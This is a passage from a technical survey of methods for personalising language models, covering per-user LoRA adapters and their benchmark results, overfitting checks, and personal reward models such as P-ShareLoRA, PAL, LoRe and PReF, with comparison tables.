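The developer then freezes the model and decides where to insert the personal adapter. Tan and colleagues keep the adapter small by using the query and value matrices in the attention layers, which determine how much each earlier token matters. But Thinking Machines' post *LoRA Without Regret* reports far better results with LoRA in every layer, especially the feed-forward layers that process each token separately, and no further benefit from adding it to attention. Raschka's *Practical Tips for Finetuning LLMs Using LoRA (Low-Rank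 Adaptation)* also recommends covering every layer. This advice comes from ordinary fine-tuning, however, and following it at the same rank would make a Llama-2-7B adapter nearly five times as large. With fifty examples from one person, the extra weights may mostly help the adapter to memorise them.

A low rank is safer for the same reason. Tan and colleagues use rank 8. Augenstein and colleagues tried ranks 4 and 32 with eight examples per person, and the gain over a pooled adapter of the same rank was never larger at rank 32 than at rank 4.

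The developer then sorts the history by date, trains on the earliest part, uses the next part to decide when to stop training, and keeps the latest part for the final test. The final test needs separate data because the middle part has already influenced training. Two kinds of leak are easy to miss. Different versions of the same text must all go in the same part. And if the training prompts include retrieved history, each prompt should draw only on items older than its example, as Tan and colleagues ensure, because later items won't be available when the adapter is in use.

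The training target depends on what the person wants. Supervised fine-tuning on their own text suits a model that drafts for them, but the loss rewards the adapter for predicting everything in that text, including its subject matter. Preference pairs are better for a model whose answers they will read. *Personalizing AI Models Using Low-rank Adaptation and Direct Preference Optimization* (Ganesh, Li et al., 2025) describes a system that collects a user's edits to the model's suggestions and trains a LoRA on them with DPO. An edited draft and its original usually share a topic, which reduces the risk of learning subject matter. DPO's frozen reference model is here the same model with the adapter switched off. However, the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both. Some supervised training on the edited versions helps prevent that.

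The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. According to the Thinking Machines post, the best rate for high-rank LoRAs is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reports that the best rate shifts whenever the rank changes, so comparing ranks at one fixed rate can mislead. It makes sense to choose the rate once, using other people's data, because a handful of held-out examples from one person is too noisy a test. Augenstein and colleagues use one rate for all users.

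Researchers agree less on how many passes to make through the data. Tan and colleagues make two or three. Raschka warns that repeated passes over a fixed dataset often make results worse, probably through overfitting. But in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) made 40 passes over 50 examples per author when training models to write paper titles. They also saw no difference when they changed the numbers of examples and passes but kept their product fixed. For instance, 20 examples seen 100 times did about as well as 63 examples seen 32 times, a product of about 2,000 in both cases. Titles are short and follow a common format, so this may not hold for longer writing.

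The developer can decide the number of passes during training by measuring the loss on the held-out part after each one. They stop once the loss rises and keep the adapter from the pass where it was lowest.

### What One PEFT Per User achieved

Tan and colleagues tested the method on seven LaMP tasks with Llama-2-7B. For each task, they trained adapters for the 100 people with the longest histories and used everyone else's data for the task training. They compared the method with profile prompting, which uses keyword matching to choose up to four items from the person's history and adds them to the prompt. They scored the writing tasks with ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words between the model's text and the person's real text on a scale from 0 to 1.

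| Task and measure | Average history | Nothing personal | Adapter alone | Four retrieved items | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation choice, accuracy | 318 items | 0.659 | 0.683 | 0.691 | 0.723 |
| News category, accuracy | 220 | 0.787 | 0.810 | 0.832 | 0.838 |
| Film tag, accuracy | 56 | 0.478 | 0.600 | 0.622 | 0.645 |
| Product rating, average error (lower is better) | 960 | 0.223 | 0.179 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
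| Headline, ROUGE-1 | 270 | 0.186 | 0.191 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| Paper title, ROUGE-1 | 443 | 0.476 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.526 |
| Tweet rewriting, ROUGE-1 | 121 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.562 | 0.581 |

The adapter outperformed the unpersonalised model on every task, but on its own it outperformed retrieving four items only for ratings and titles. Combining the adapter with retrieval worked best on every task except ratings.

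Film tags improved far more than headlines. A headline depends mostly on the article, and a person's style affects only a few of its words. A film gets one of 15 tags, and people tend to reuse the same ones. One user in the paper often chose "based on a book", and an adapter can learn that habit quickly. A separate profile prompt that contained little more than the person's most common tag raised accuracy from 0.478 to 0.534, nearly half of the adapter's gain. But habit probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Adapters trained on people's tags without the film descriptions reached only 0.499, which suggests that the full adapter also learned which films a person gives which tag.

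Sui and colleagues ran the method again on six of the tasks, with the same base model and three runs per task. The film tagging score rose from 0.470 to 0.619. The headline score rose from 0.186 to 0.216, a much larger gain than the original 0.005. The adapter alone now beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, though by only 0.003 on tweets. This was partly because retrieval did worse than before, scoring 0.552 on film tags. How an adapter compares with a prompt evidently depends a good deal on how well each is set up.

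Tan and colleagues also ran a test in which they kept only the 100 past items least similar to each question. On the citation task, which asks which of two papers a researcher would cite, retrieving one item into the prompt then scored 0.626, worse than using no history. The adapter stayed at 0.683. A plausible explanation is that an irrelevant item in the prompt can skew the model's answer, whereas an adapter averages over everything it trained on.

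That result comes from a citation test with only 123 questions, however. The scores correspond to 84 correct answers for the adapter, 77 for retrieval and 81 for the unpersonalised model, so the adapter's lead of three over no personalisation could easily be chance. Results on the other tasks were mixed. With irrelevant history, the adapter kept part of its gain on paper titles (0.493, against 0.476 without personalisation) but lost nearly all of it on tweets (0.528 against 0.527), where retrieval still scored 0.543. The paper presents this as a test of shifting behaviour, but the test varies the history's similarity to the question rather than its age, so it provides evidence about new topics and little about later dates.

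### Why very active users flatter the method

A personal adapter should work best for the 100 most active users, because they supply more examples and random quirks in any one example matter less. The comparison with retrieval also favours the adapter, which was trained on an average of 960 past ratings, while the prompt held at most four. As Tan and colleagues added more items to the prompt, the added benefit of an adapter shrank. Llama-2-7B could process only about 4,000 tokens at once, but a current model could process the whole of an average film-tagging history, which is roughly 5,000 tokens.

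Tan and colleagues also tested less active users, with 20 in each band of activity. The adapter combined with retrieval stayed ahead in every band, but its lead was smaller for users with shorter histories.

Augenstein and colleagues tested a more ordinary case, with eight examples per person and two small models of the kind that run on phones. The tasks were product reviews, Reddit posts and paper titles, and the people were new to the pooled adapter. Training a personal LoRA raised ROUGE-1 by between 0.06 and 0.21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the pooled adapter. On the same scale, Tan and colleagues' adapters gained 4.3 points on titles. Each person's training consisted of just two updates, so these adapters had little chance to overfit, or to learn much. (Remedies for short histories are a subject of their own.)

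### Which kind of adapter

LoRA is the usual choice, but *PEFT-U* (Clarke, Heng and colleagues, 2024) compared it with five other kinds of added weights. The study used datasets in which several people had labelled the same texts for hate speech, emotion or humour, and treated each annotator as a user. It kept only tasks where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was no higher than 0.5, so a model that gives everyone the same answer must often be wrong. The base model was Flan-T5, an early instruction-following model, and the alternative to training was a prompt with three randomly chosen examples from the same person.

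The average in the table below covers 13 tasks. The last two columns show results for one of them, TweetEval, in which 20 people each labelled 200 tweets. For this task, Clarke and colleagues also gave every method the same number of weights.

| Method | Trained weights per person | Average accuracy | TweetEval, original size | TweetEval, 111,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | None | 47.9% | 61.5% | – |
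| Bottleneck adapters | 3.5 million | 64.4% | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| LoRA | 880,000 | 59.5% | 69.5% | 66.2% |
| Prefix tuning | 370,000 | 51.1% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
| IA³ | 111,000 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| P-tuning | 1.8 million | 48.4% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Prompt tuning | 31,000 | 47.6% | 59.8% | 50.0% |

Houlsby and colleagues introduced bottleneck adapters. IA³ rescales numbers inside the model. Prefix tuning, P-tuning and prompt tuning train vectors that take the place of extra tokens, so they are not profile prompting, despite their names.

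Bottleneck adapters did best overall, but they had four times as many weights as LoRA. At equal size, LoRA led by two points. More weights did not always help, since prompt tuning's accuracy on TweetEval fell by almost ten points when Clarke and colleagues raised its weights from about 15,000 to 111,000. Tan and colleagues also found that LoRA usually beat IA³ and prompt tuning, so LoRA is a reasonable default.

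The large lead over prompting is harder to interpret. Clarke and colleagues did not first train Flan-T5 on the tasks with other people's labels, so each personal adapter had to learn both the task and the person's preferences. A single adapter trained on everyone's labels might have achieved much of the same gain. Some of the disagreement between annotators may also come from careless labelling.

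### Restoring a person's style

*Small Is Enough* (July 2026) tested an adapter on the narrower job of turning AI-edited text back into the style of the person who wrote it. The author supplied about 36 of his own scientific papers, which yielded 487 usable paragraphs. Three small language models each paraphrased every paragraph, and the adapter learned to turn the paraphrases back into the originals. To vary the inputs, the program sometimes swapped in stereotypical AI vocabulary ("utilize" for "use") or added small errors. The data were split by paragraph, with 414 for training and 73 held out, so no original appeared in both sets.

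The loss excluded the paraphrases, so the adapter did not learn to produce the machine prose it was supposed to remove. Because every training example showed the same kind of rewriting, the finished model could rewrite a paragraph without an instruction.

The study trained rank-8 adapters for four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The smallest model did as well as the largest on a composite score of content, style and the removal of AI phrases, which ranged only from 0.689 to 0.695. But five language models used as raters judged the larger models' texts to seem less AI-written. Training on a laptop's graphics processor took about 10 minutes for the smallest model and 68 for the largest. The study doesn't show how little data would be enough, because every adapter trained on the same 414 paragraphs, around 120,000 words.

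The adapters removed about half of the listed AI phrases and preserved the meaning well, but recovered almost none of the author's style. A classifier trained to tell his paragraphs from the AI paraphrases gave the rewrites a 51% to 53% probability of being his, which is close to chance. A second measure, based on features such as sentence length and punctuation, showed no shift towards his style, but paragraph length dominated it so heavily that it could hardly have detected one. The adapters seem to have learned to make AI prose plainer, which an adapter trained on many authors might do equally well. The study covers one person, whose papers had co-authors, and did not compare the adapters with a prompt or with the base model alone.

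### Signs of overfitting

*Small Is Enough* also measured the clearest sign of overfitting in a single adapter, a held-out loss that rises while training continues.

| Model size | Training loss, average over three passes | Held-out loss after one pass | Held-out loss after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.45 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.51 |
| 3 billion | 1.18 | 1.40 | 1.46 |
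| 7 billion | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.43 |

The larger models fitted the training paragraphs more closely, but their loss on the held-out paragraphs then rose more. The largest model's loss rose by 0.10 between the first and third passes, which means it gave correct tokens about 10% less probability on average. By then it predicted the author's held-out paragraphs less well than the 3-billion-parameter model had after one pass. Stopping when held-out loss rose would have ended training early for the three larger models.

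Held-out loss is useful for detecting problems, but a low value doesn't guarantee better writing. On reviews and Reddit posts, Augenstein and colleagues' personal LoRAs lowered held-out loss for at least 94% of people but raised ROUGE-1 for only 50% to 60%. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next word when all the previous words are the person's own. When the model generates text, each word depends on the words the model has already chosen, and small improvements in prediction can disappear.

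Reading the adapter's output is therefore worthwhile. One bad sign is a phrase that the person used a few times and the model now uses constantly. A developer can check for this by comparing how often the output and the person's held-out texts repeat word sequences from the training texts. Some repetition is part of the person's style, so it is only a problem when the output repeats more than the held-out texts do. Another bad sign is a copied topic, such as when an adapter trained on a researcher's papers brings up data privacy while rewriting a paragraph about coffee. *Small Is Enough* includes such a paragraph, and the printed excerpts stay on the subject, although the smallest model dropped the material on brewing methods.

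Swapping adapters between people tests whether the gain is personal. If someone else's adapter works equally well, the training taught the model the task or a general style. Augenstein and colleagues ran this test with adapters that a separate network generated from each person's examples. ROUGE-1 on product reviews was 34.1 with the right person's examples and 31.9 with a stranger's, compared with 33.1 for the pooled adapter. The generated adapters therefore captured something specific to the person, or at least to what that person reviewed.

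### Adapter or prompt

Zhang, Ni and colleagues used newer models to compare fine-tuning for each author with a prompt containing five of the author's texts. On paper titles, fine-tuning scored 0.461 and the prompt 0.372 with Qwen3-8B, and 0.382 and 0.283 with Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning also scored higher on headlines and tweets. But Tan and colleagues' older Llama-2-7B scored 0.476 on titles after being trained on the task with other people's data, without any personal data. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that much of what the models learned from training on each author was how to write a title. Zhang, Ni and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the model's next-token scores without changing any weights, did slightly better than fine-tuning on average.

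The best evidence from human readers concerns famous novelists. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked AI models and writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors. Readers then compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which. When the models had only a prompt with 20 excerpts and a description of the style, the published odds ratios imply that expert readers judged the AI version closer to the author about 29% of the time. After the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on an author's complete works, the figure was 74%.

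This is a large difference, but nobody compared the fine-tuned and prompted texts directly. The prompted condition also covered more authors and two additional models. Complete works are far more text than most people have written, though among these complete works the amount of text made no clear difference to the results. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the output for copied passages and found little overlap with the originals, so memorised text doesn't explain the readers' preference.

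An adapter costs more at the start than a long prompt but less with each use. Tan and colleagues' adapters each took between 7 seconds and 7 minutes to train. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a novelist and generating a book's length of text cost between 25 and 276 dollars. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning needed 583 times as many tokens as prompting. If all tokens cost the same, fine-tuning would become cheaper than prompting after about 583 requests, or later if training tokens cost more. A long prompt also slows down every answer and takes up space that the conversation may need.

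Tan and colleagues present privacy and ownership as reasons to prefer adapters, since people could download the base model and train on their own machines. But privacy depends more on where the model runs than on whether the personal information is in an adapter or a prompt. A prompt is just as private if the model runs locally, and fine-tuning through a company's service means uploading the whole history. Training on phones is difficult because it needs far more memory than running a model does. Augenstein and colleagues consider it infeasible for the best models that phones can run, even on high-end phones with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory. A person can own and keep an adapter, but it works only with the base model it was trained for, while a written profile can be used with any model.

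Prompts are much easier to correct than adapters. If a user's profile wrongly lists a preference for formal prose, the user can delete that line. To correct the same mistake in an adapter, the developer has to find the training examples responsible, remove them and train again. Adding new data also requires more training. Switching an adapter off restores the base model but removes everything the adapter learned, right or wrong.

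Adapters and prompts have different weaknesses, so they often work best together. Augenstein and colleagues suggest putting lasting traits such as tone into the weights and using the prompt for what the current request needs. Tan and colleagues' results support using both, though the adapter sometimes added very little to four retrieved items (0.001 on headlines and 0.006 on news categories). A prompt is a better starting point for someone who has a short history or whose needs change often. A separate adapter makes more sense for someone with hundreds of examples of a task they repeat, although later methods that share parts between people score higher and need far less storage per person.

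## Learning what each person prefers with a reward model

A personal reward model predicts which of two answers a person would choose. This is a narrower task than that of an adapter trained on the person's texts, which has to produce whole answers. The reward model learns from choices, which take people little effort to make, and its scores can help select the output of any language model, whereas an adapter works only with its own base model. But data is just as scarce for reward models, which have billions of weights, while most people will supply a few dozen preference pairs at best. The main design decision is therefore how much of the model people should share. Researchers usually compare designs by their accuracy on held-out choices, which doesn't measure the quality of generated answers.

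### Separate reward models and shared adapters

The simplest design trains a separate reward model on each person's preference pairs. Other people's tastes can't distort the scores, and the fit should be excellent with enough data, but few people supply enough. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), separate models trained for simulated users performed poorly and needed about 25 times as many choices to match a design that shares most of the model across users.

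*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces P-ShareLoRA, in which everyone shares LoRA's output-side matrix $B$ and each person has their own input-side matrix $A$. The reward model can therefore respond to different features for different people, but it can adjust its internal outputs only in directions that everyone shares.

They also prove a sample-complexity result, which describes how the data needed from each person grows with the size of the problem. For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, a LoRA of rank $r$ and $N$ people, the amount is roughly proportional to

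- $dk$ when training the full matrix for each person,
- $r(d+k)$ when training a separate LoRA for each person,
- $r(d/N + k)$ when everyone shares $B$.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8 with 100 people, these come to 16.8 million, 65,536 and about 33,100. These figures are relative sizes, not numbers of preference pairs. Almost all of the saving comes from using LoRA. For a square matrix, sharing $B$ at most halves what remains, because the data needed to learn $B$ is split across people but each person must still supply enough to learn their own $A$.

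The proof assumes that some setting of the reward model's weights reproduces each person's true scores, that scores change smoothly with the weights, and that choices follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry. It also assumes that training finds the best fit exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. If people differ in more ways than the shared $B$ can represent, more data won't remove all of the error.

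Liu, Wang and colleagues tested P-ShareLoRA on data from the five most active annotators of Reddit TL;DR, with 5,373 training pairs each. It reached 74.65% accuracy with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method, and 66.93% compared with 66.13% with the older GPT-J. These gains are slightly inflated, because the paper tried three variants and a different one did best on each model. Both of these variants began with pooled training. Even with $B$ shared, each person had about 8.4 million weights of their own, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work for someone who supplies fifty pairs.

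### Describing the person to a shared model

Developers can share far more by using one reward model for everybody and giving it a description of the person as an input. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, learn a user vector for each person (strictly, a few vectors, each the size of a token's) and place it before the prompt. Training uses every preference pair in two ways, with the person's vector $u$ and with a generic vector $u_0$ that is the same for everyone:

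$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha \log P(A \succ B \mid u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(A \succ B \mid u_0).$$

Here $A \succ B$ means that the person preferred A, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The generic term keeps an average model for people without data. Li, Lipton and Leqi applied the idea to DPO, which changes the language model itself, but the same loss can train a reward model.

A new person has no vector and so gets the average. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VPL, that avoids this by treating the vector as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that is inferred because it can't be observed. An encoder network infers the vector from the person's past preference pairs, and the reward model takes it as an extra input when scoring answers. Training adds noise to the vectors so that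 the reward model learns sensible scores for the whole range of possible people, not only for those it has seen.

VPL can therefore serve a new person without any training, but it may make poor use of additional choices. On Shenfeld and colleagues' simulated users, it scored 78% after five choices and 80% after both ten and twenty. Their method, which refits a few weights for each person, scored 77%, 83% and 85% with the same numbers of choices. The newer *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* replaces the vector with a written summary of the person's preferences. This resembles profile prompting, except that the text goes to the reward model. The person could also read the summary and object to it.

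Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe taste as a position in space. The model places each answer at a point and gives each person an ideal point, and people tend to prefer whichever answer is nearer. If $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the distances from the ideal point to the two answers, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(d_B^2 - d_A^2).$$

An ideal point can represent a preference for medium-length summaries, because an answer can miss it by being too long or too short. To save data, PAL makes each person's ideal point a weighted average of a few shared prototypes, so it only has to learn one weight per prototype for a new person. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt, since the same person may want a short answer about a train time and a long one about a diagnosis.

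With ten choices from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of new users' choices on a version of Reddit TL;DR, close to its 92.8% for users seen in training. Li, Lipton and Leqi's method scored 91.0% on seen users but 55.3% on new ones. However, the preferences were generated by a rule under which most users always preferred the longer summary and a minority always preferred the shorter one. PAL only had to identify which group each person belonged to, and ten choices are plenty for that. On annotators' real choices in Bose and colleagues' test, PAL's accuracy was about 64%.

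### Building scores from a shared basis

The most compact design uses an idea from recommender systems. Preferences can be represented as a table with a row for each person, a column for each possible answer, and a score in every cell. We observe only a few comparisons from each row, but if every row is a weighted mixture of the same $K$ basis rows, then $K$ weights are enough to fill in a person's whole row. LoRe and PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) both rely on this assumption. Because there are too many possible answers to list, both methods train a network to compute the $K$ basis scores for any prompt and answer.

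Write these scores as $\phi(x,y)$, a list of $K$ numbers, and let $w_u$ be person $u$'s weights. That person's reward for an answer is the weighted sum $r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(w_u \cdot \phi(x,A) - w_u \cdot \phi(x,B)\big) = \sigma(\Delta\phi \cdot w_u),$$

where $\Delta\phi = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$ is the difference in basis scores.

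Suppose two basis scores happen to measure detail and brevity, and $\Delta\phi = (1, -2)$, so answer A is one point better on detail and two points worse on brevity. Someone with weights (0.9, 0.1), who cares mainly about detail, has a total of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, and $\sigma(0.7)$ gives a 67% chance of choosing A. Someone with weights (0.2, 0.8), who cares mainly about brevity, has a total of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −1.4, which gives a 20% chance.

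Developers learn the basis and the seen users' weights together, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is harder than learning either alone, because the two are multiplied together and training can settle on poor solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the problem by starting from the main patterns in the table of who chose what, then penalising large user weights as training continues. That starting point requires many people to have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants had not, so the team had language models play them and supply the missing judgements, which means the PRISM results partly reflect simulated people.

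For a new person, the basis stays fixed and only $w_u$ changes. The task becomes logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with $K$ unknowns. Each time the person picks A over B, a training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by

$$w_u \leftarrow w_u + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\Delta\phi \cdot w_u)\big)\,\Delta\phi.$$

The step is larger when the model had given the choice a low probability. If a new person's weights start at (0.5, 0.5), answer A in the example has a 38% chance of being chosen. If the person then chooses A, with $\eta = 0.2$, the weights become (0.62, 0.25) and A's chance rises to 53%. The update also changes predictions for pairs the person has never seen. An answer that is better by one point on brevity alone now has a 56% chance of being chosen, down from 62%. These changes help on new prompts only if the basis scores measure the same qualities there and the person's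 choice wasn't a mistake.

PReF refits the weights to all of the person's choices so far, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It picks each question to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. Using more than six basis scores brought little improvement on the augmented PRISM data.

LoRe requires a person's weights to be positive or zero and to sum to one, so two people can't use the same basis score in opposite ways. Reward Basis Decomposition, a method from Eldagla and colleagues, allows negative weights. They compared the two methods on their invented users with conflicting tastes. With a single basis score, LoRe's accuracy was 51%, close to chance, while Reward Basis Decomposition's was 89%. LoRe caught up once it had two basis scores, since it could then learn one for liking a quality and one for disliking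 it.

### What the basis scores mean

Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label each main dimension of the basis scores, using the answers that scored highest and lowest on it. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The team had built its simulated users from seven traits of this kind, so the result shows that the method can recover traits built into simulated users, but not that real people's preferences divide up the same way.

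Eldagla and colleagues also point out that when weights can be negative, many different bases give exactly the same predictions. In the example, we could replace the detail score with the sum of detail and brevity, and leave brevity as it is. The difference between the answers becomes (−1, −2), so A now looks worse on both scores. But if we also change the detail-lover's weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, −0.8), the total is still 0.7. The same substitution works for every person and every pair of answers. We therefore can't determine which basis is right from preference data, however much we collect, so a label attached to a single basis score has no fixed meaning.

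The combined scores do not depend on this arbitrary choice. Eldagla and colleagues therefore examined the direction that their method's shared weights produce in the reward model's internal space, and how each person's correction changes it. On Community Alignment, the shared direction was detectably linked to seven of eleven named concepts. The links to confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting remained after the researchers removed what the direction shared with the original reward model. Answer length did not explain people's choices.

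Even these links are weak. The alignments with the eleven concepts were all below 0.08, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. They also depend on which language model wrote the example texts that define each concept. When Eldagla and colleagues used a different model, the new direction for "repetition" pointed weakly the opposite way from the original, with a similarity of −0.25. When they fitted the shared direction separately to two halves of the annotators, the two directions had a similarity of only 0.37, although they predicted choices almost equally well. The shared part therefore predicts choices more reliably than it describes what people value.

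There was even less to interpret in the personal directions because they were almost identical to the shared one. This fits the paper's finding that personal corrections did not improve predictions on real data.

The paper describes a bug in LoRe's released code that gives another reason not to read meaning into a basis. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, so only the rejected answers had stray brackets and quotation marks. The reward model learned to detect this punctuation, and every basis score converged on measuring it. Held-out accuracy was about 98% because the held-out pairs had the same flaw, and it fell to about 59% after the correction.

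### Which design predicts best

Published rankings depend heavily on who ran the test. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) introduces a basis method called VRF and reruns the earlier designs on PersonalLLM's simulated users. The table compares the paper's results with those of Bose and colleagues for the most diverse population, averaged over seen and new users.

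| Reward model | Accuracy in Bose and colleagues' test | Accuracy in the VRF test |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 86.4% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| PAL | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| LoRe | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| PReF | – | 87.7% |
| VRF | – | 95.3% |

Each paper reports that its own method performs best. In the VRF test, the pooled model beats all four earlier personal designs, including in the two less diverse populations. PReF's average score hides overfitting, since it scores 94.4% on seen users and 81.1% on new ones. The pooled model scores high even in a diverse population because the pairs are easy. In Bose and colleagues' version, each pair contains a simulated user's best and worst answers out of eight, and even quite different users tend to agree about those.

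*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, none of them the authors' own, on three datasets, using models of about seven billion weights. Conditional modelling puts the user's ID in the input as text. Group preference optimisation, or GPO, adds a small network trained to predict people's choices from a few examples, an approach called meta-learning. Retrieval is a form of profile prompting that puts three of the user's past choices in a language model's prompt and asks which answer the user would prefer.

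The datasets contain many judgements but very few users. P-SOUPS has six artificial personas with opposing tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. PersonalLLM supplied eight users, each an existing reward model. Only Reddit TL;DR has real users, and Dong and colleagues used its five most active annotators. The table gives accuracy with each dataset's largest training set.

| Method | P-SOUPS (6 users) | PersonalLLM (8 users) | Reddit TL;DR (5 users) |
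|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Retrieval into a prompt | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Conditional on user ID | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One reward model per person | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Li, Lipton and Leqi's user vectors | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The choice of method made the biggest difference when users disagreed the most. On P-SOUPS, where at least one user disagreed with the others on nearly every pair, user vectors beat a model conditioned on the user's ID by 36 percentage points. Training a separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline, which shared learning through user vectors beat by at most six points. These users had thousands of training examples, which explains why separate models did so much better than in Shenfeld and colleagues' test.

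On P-SOUPS, sharing across users hurt accuracy when data was scarce, which is when one might expect it to help most. With 1,000 training examples, separate models scored 74% and user vectors 55%, and the user vectors pulled ahead only with 10,000. This is probably because the six users have opposed tastes, which leaves little in common to share, and because the model must also learn how to use the vectors.

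The gains were much smaller for the five real people. User vectors scored 68%, three percentage points more than a reward model with no training on this dataset. A majority vote of the annotators agreed with each individual 81% to 87% of the time (slightly inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority). So the models' main failure was in predicting what the group as a whole liked, and better knowledge of the individuals would not have fixed that.

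Averages can also hide poor predictions for people with unusual tastes. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model correctly predicted 35% of that user's choices, user vectors 57%, a separate model 71% and GPO 81%. VPL's results were identical to the pooled model's for all eight users. Unless the published table is wrong, VPL had learned to make the same predictions regardless of who was judging.

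Dong and colleagues tested methods on new users in PersonalLLM, using 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each. GPO scored 83%, 85% and 85%, and a separate model trained on all of a user's data scored 85%. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs gave 71% to 73%, slightly below the 74% it scored without this fine-tuning. Using the reward model of the most similar user seen in training gave 73% to 75%. GPO did very well on PersonalLLM, whose simulated users never contradict themselves, but it did worse than the pooled model on the real annotators of Reddit TL;DR.

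Dong and colleagues also looked for a personalisation tax. They took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and correct answers, fine-tuned it on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better. The paper reports falls of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. P-SOUPS did the most damage:

| Reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
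|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Conditional on user ID | 70% | 54% | 74% |
| One per person | 82% | 77% | 76% |

The pooled model lost more than the personal ones, so personalisation can't be the whole cause. Training on P-SOUPS seems harmful in itself, perhaps because a pooled model gains very little from its contradictory labels while they disrupt what it had already learned. On Reddit TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing. All these losses were measured in reward models' choices between finished answers. Dong and colleagues did not test whether a language model steered by these scores would write less safe answers, though a reward model that prefers unsafe answers would plainly steer it badly.

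### Turning scores into answers

Developers can use the scores to train a language model, or an adapter for it, to produce answers that score highly for the person. Liu, Wang and colleagues' procedure uses a separate run of reinforcement learning for each user. Writing an answer then takes no more computation than usual, but each person needs a stored adapter and a training run, which must be repeated if their tastes change. If the scores are built from a basis, developers can instead train one language model for each basis score and combine the models according to the person's weights. Bose and colleagues recommend this because the language model then needs no training for a new person.

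Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged. It generates $N$ answers, scores them with the personal reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. If the two answers in the worked example were the candidates, the detail-lover would get A and the brevity-lover would get B. The method works even with a model that developers can reach only through a company's service. However, it can only choose from the answers the model writes, and sixteen candidates take about sixteen times as much computation to generate as one.

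Guided decoding applies the reward model's scores while the language model is writing. At each step, an additional network estimates how well the finished answer would score after each likely next token, and the system raises the probability of tokens with high estimates. This method can produce answers that ordinary sampling rarely would, but it needs access to the language model's token probabilities and extra computation for every token.

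| Use of the scores | Language-model training per person | Stored per person with a basis | Extra cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a personal adapter | One full run | An adapter, often millions of weights | None |
| Combine models trained for each basis score | None | $K$ weights | Combining up to $K$ models |
| Best of $N$ | None | $K$ weights | $N - 1$ more answers, plus scoring all $N$ |
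| Guided decoding | None | $K$ weights | Score estimates at every token |

Training P-ShareLoRA's reward models for five annotators took about six hours on one data-centre graphics processor. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a basis and weights for 200 people in about three minutes on an ordinary processor, after a reward model had converted the answers into lists of numbers. Fitting weights for a new person takes even less computation.

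Shenfeld and colleagues tested both methods that leave the language model unchanged. On the augmented PRISM data, they used guided decoding with a 7-billion-parameter model, and language models judged the answers in the role of the users. With five choices from each user, the personalised answers beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time. When the prompt instead included participants' own descriptions of what they wanted, the answers won 61.9% of the time. The comparison favoured PReF because it had learned from the same kind of artificial judge that scored the answers.

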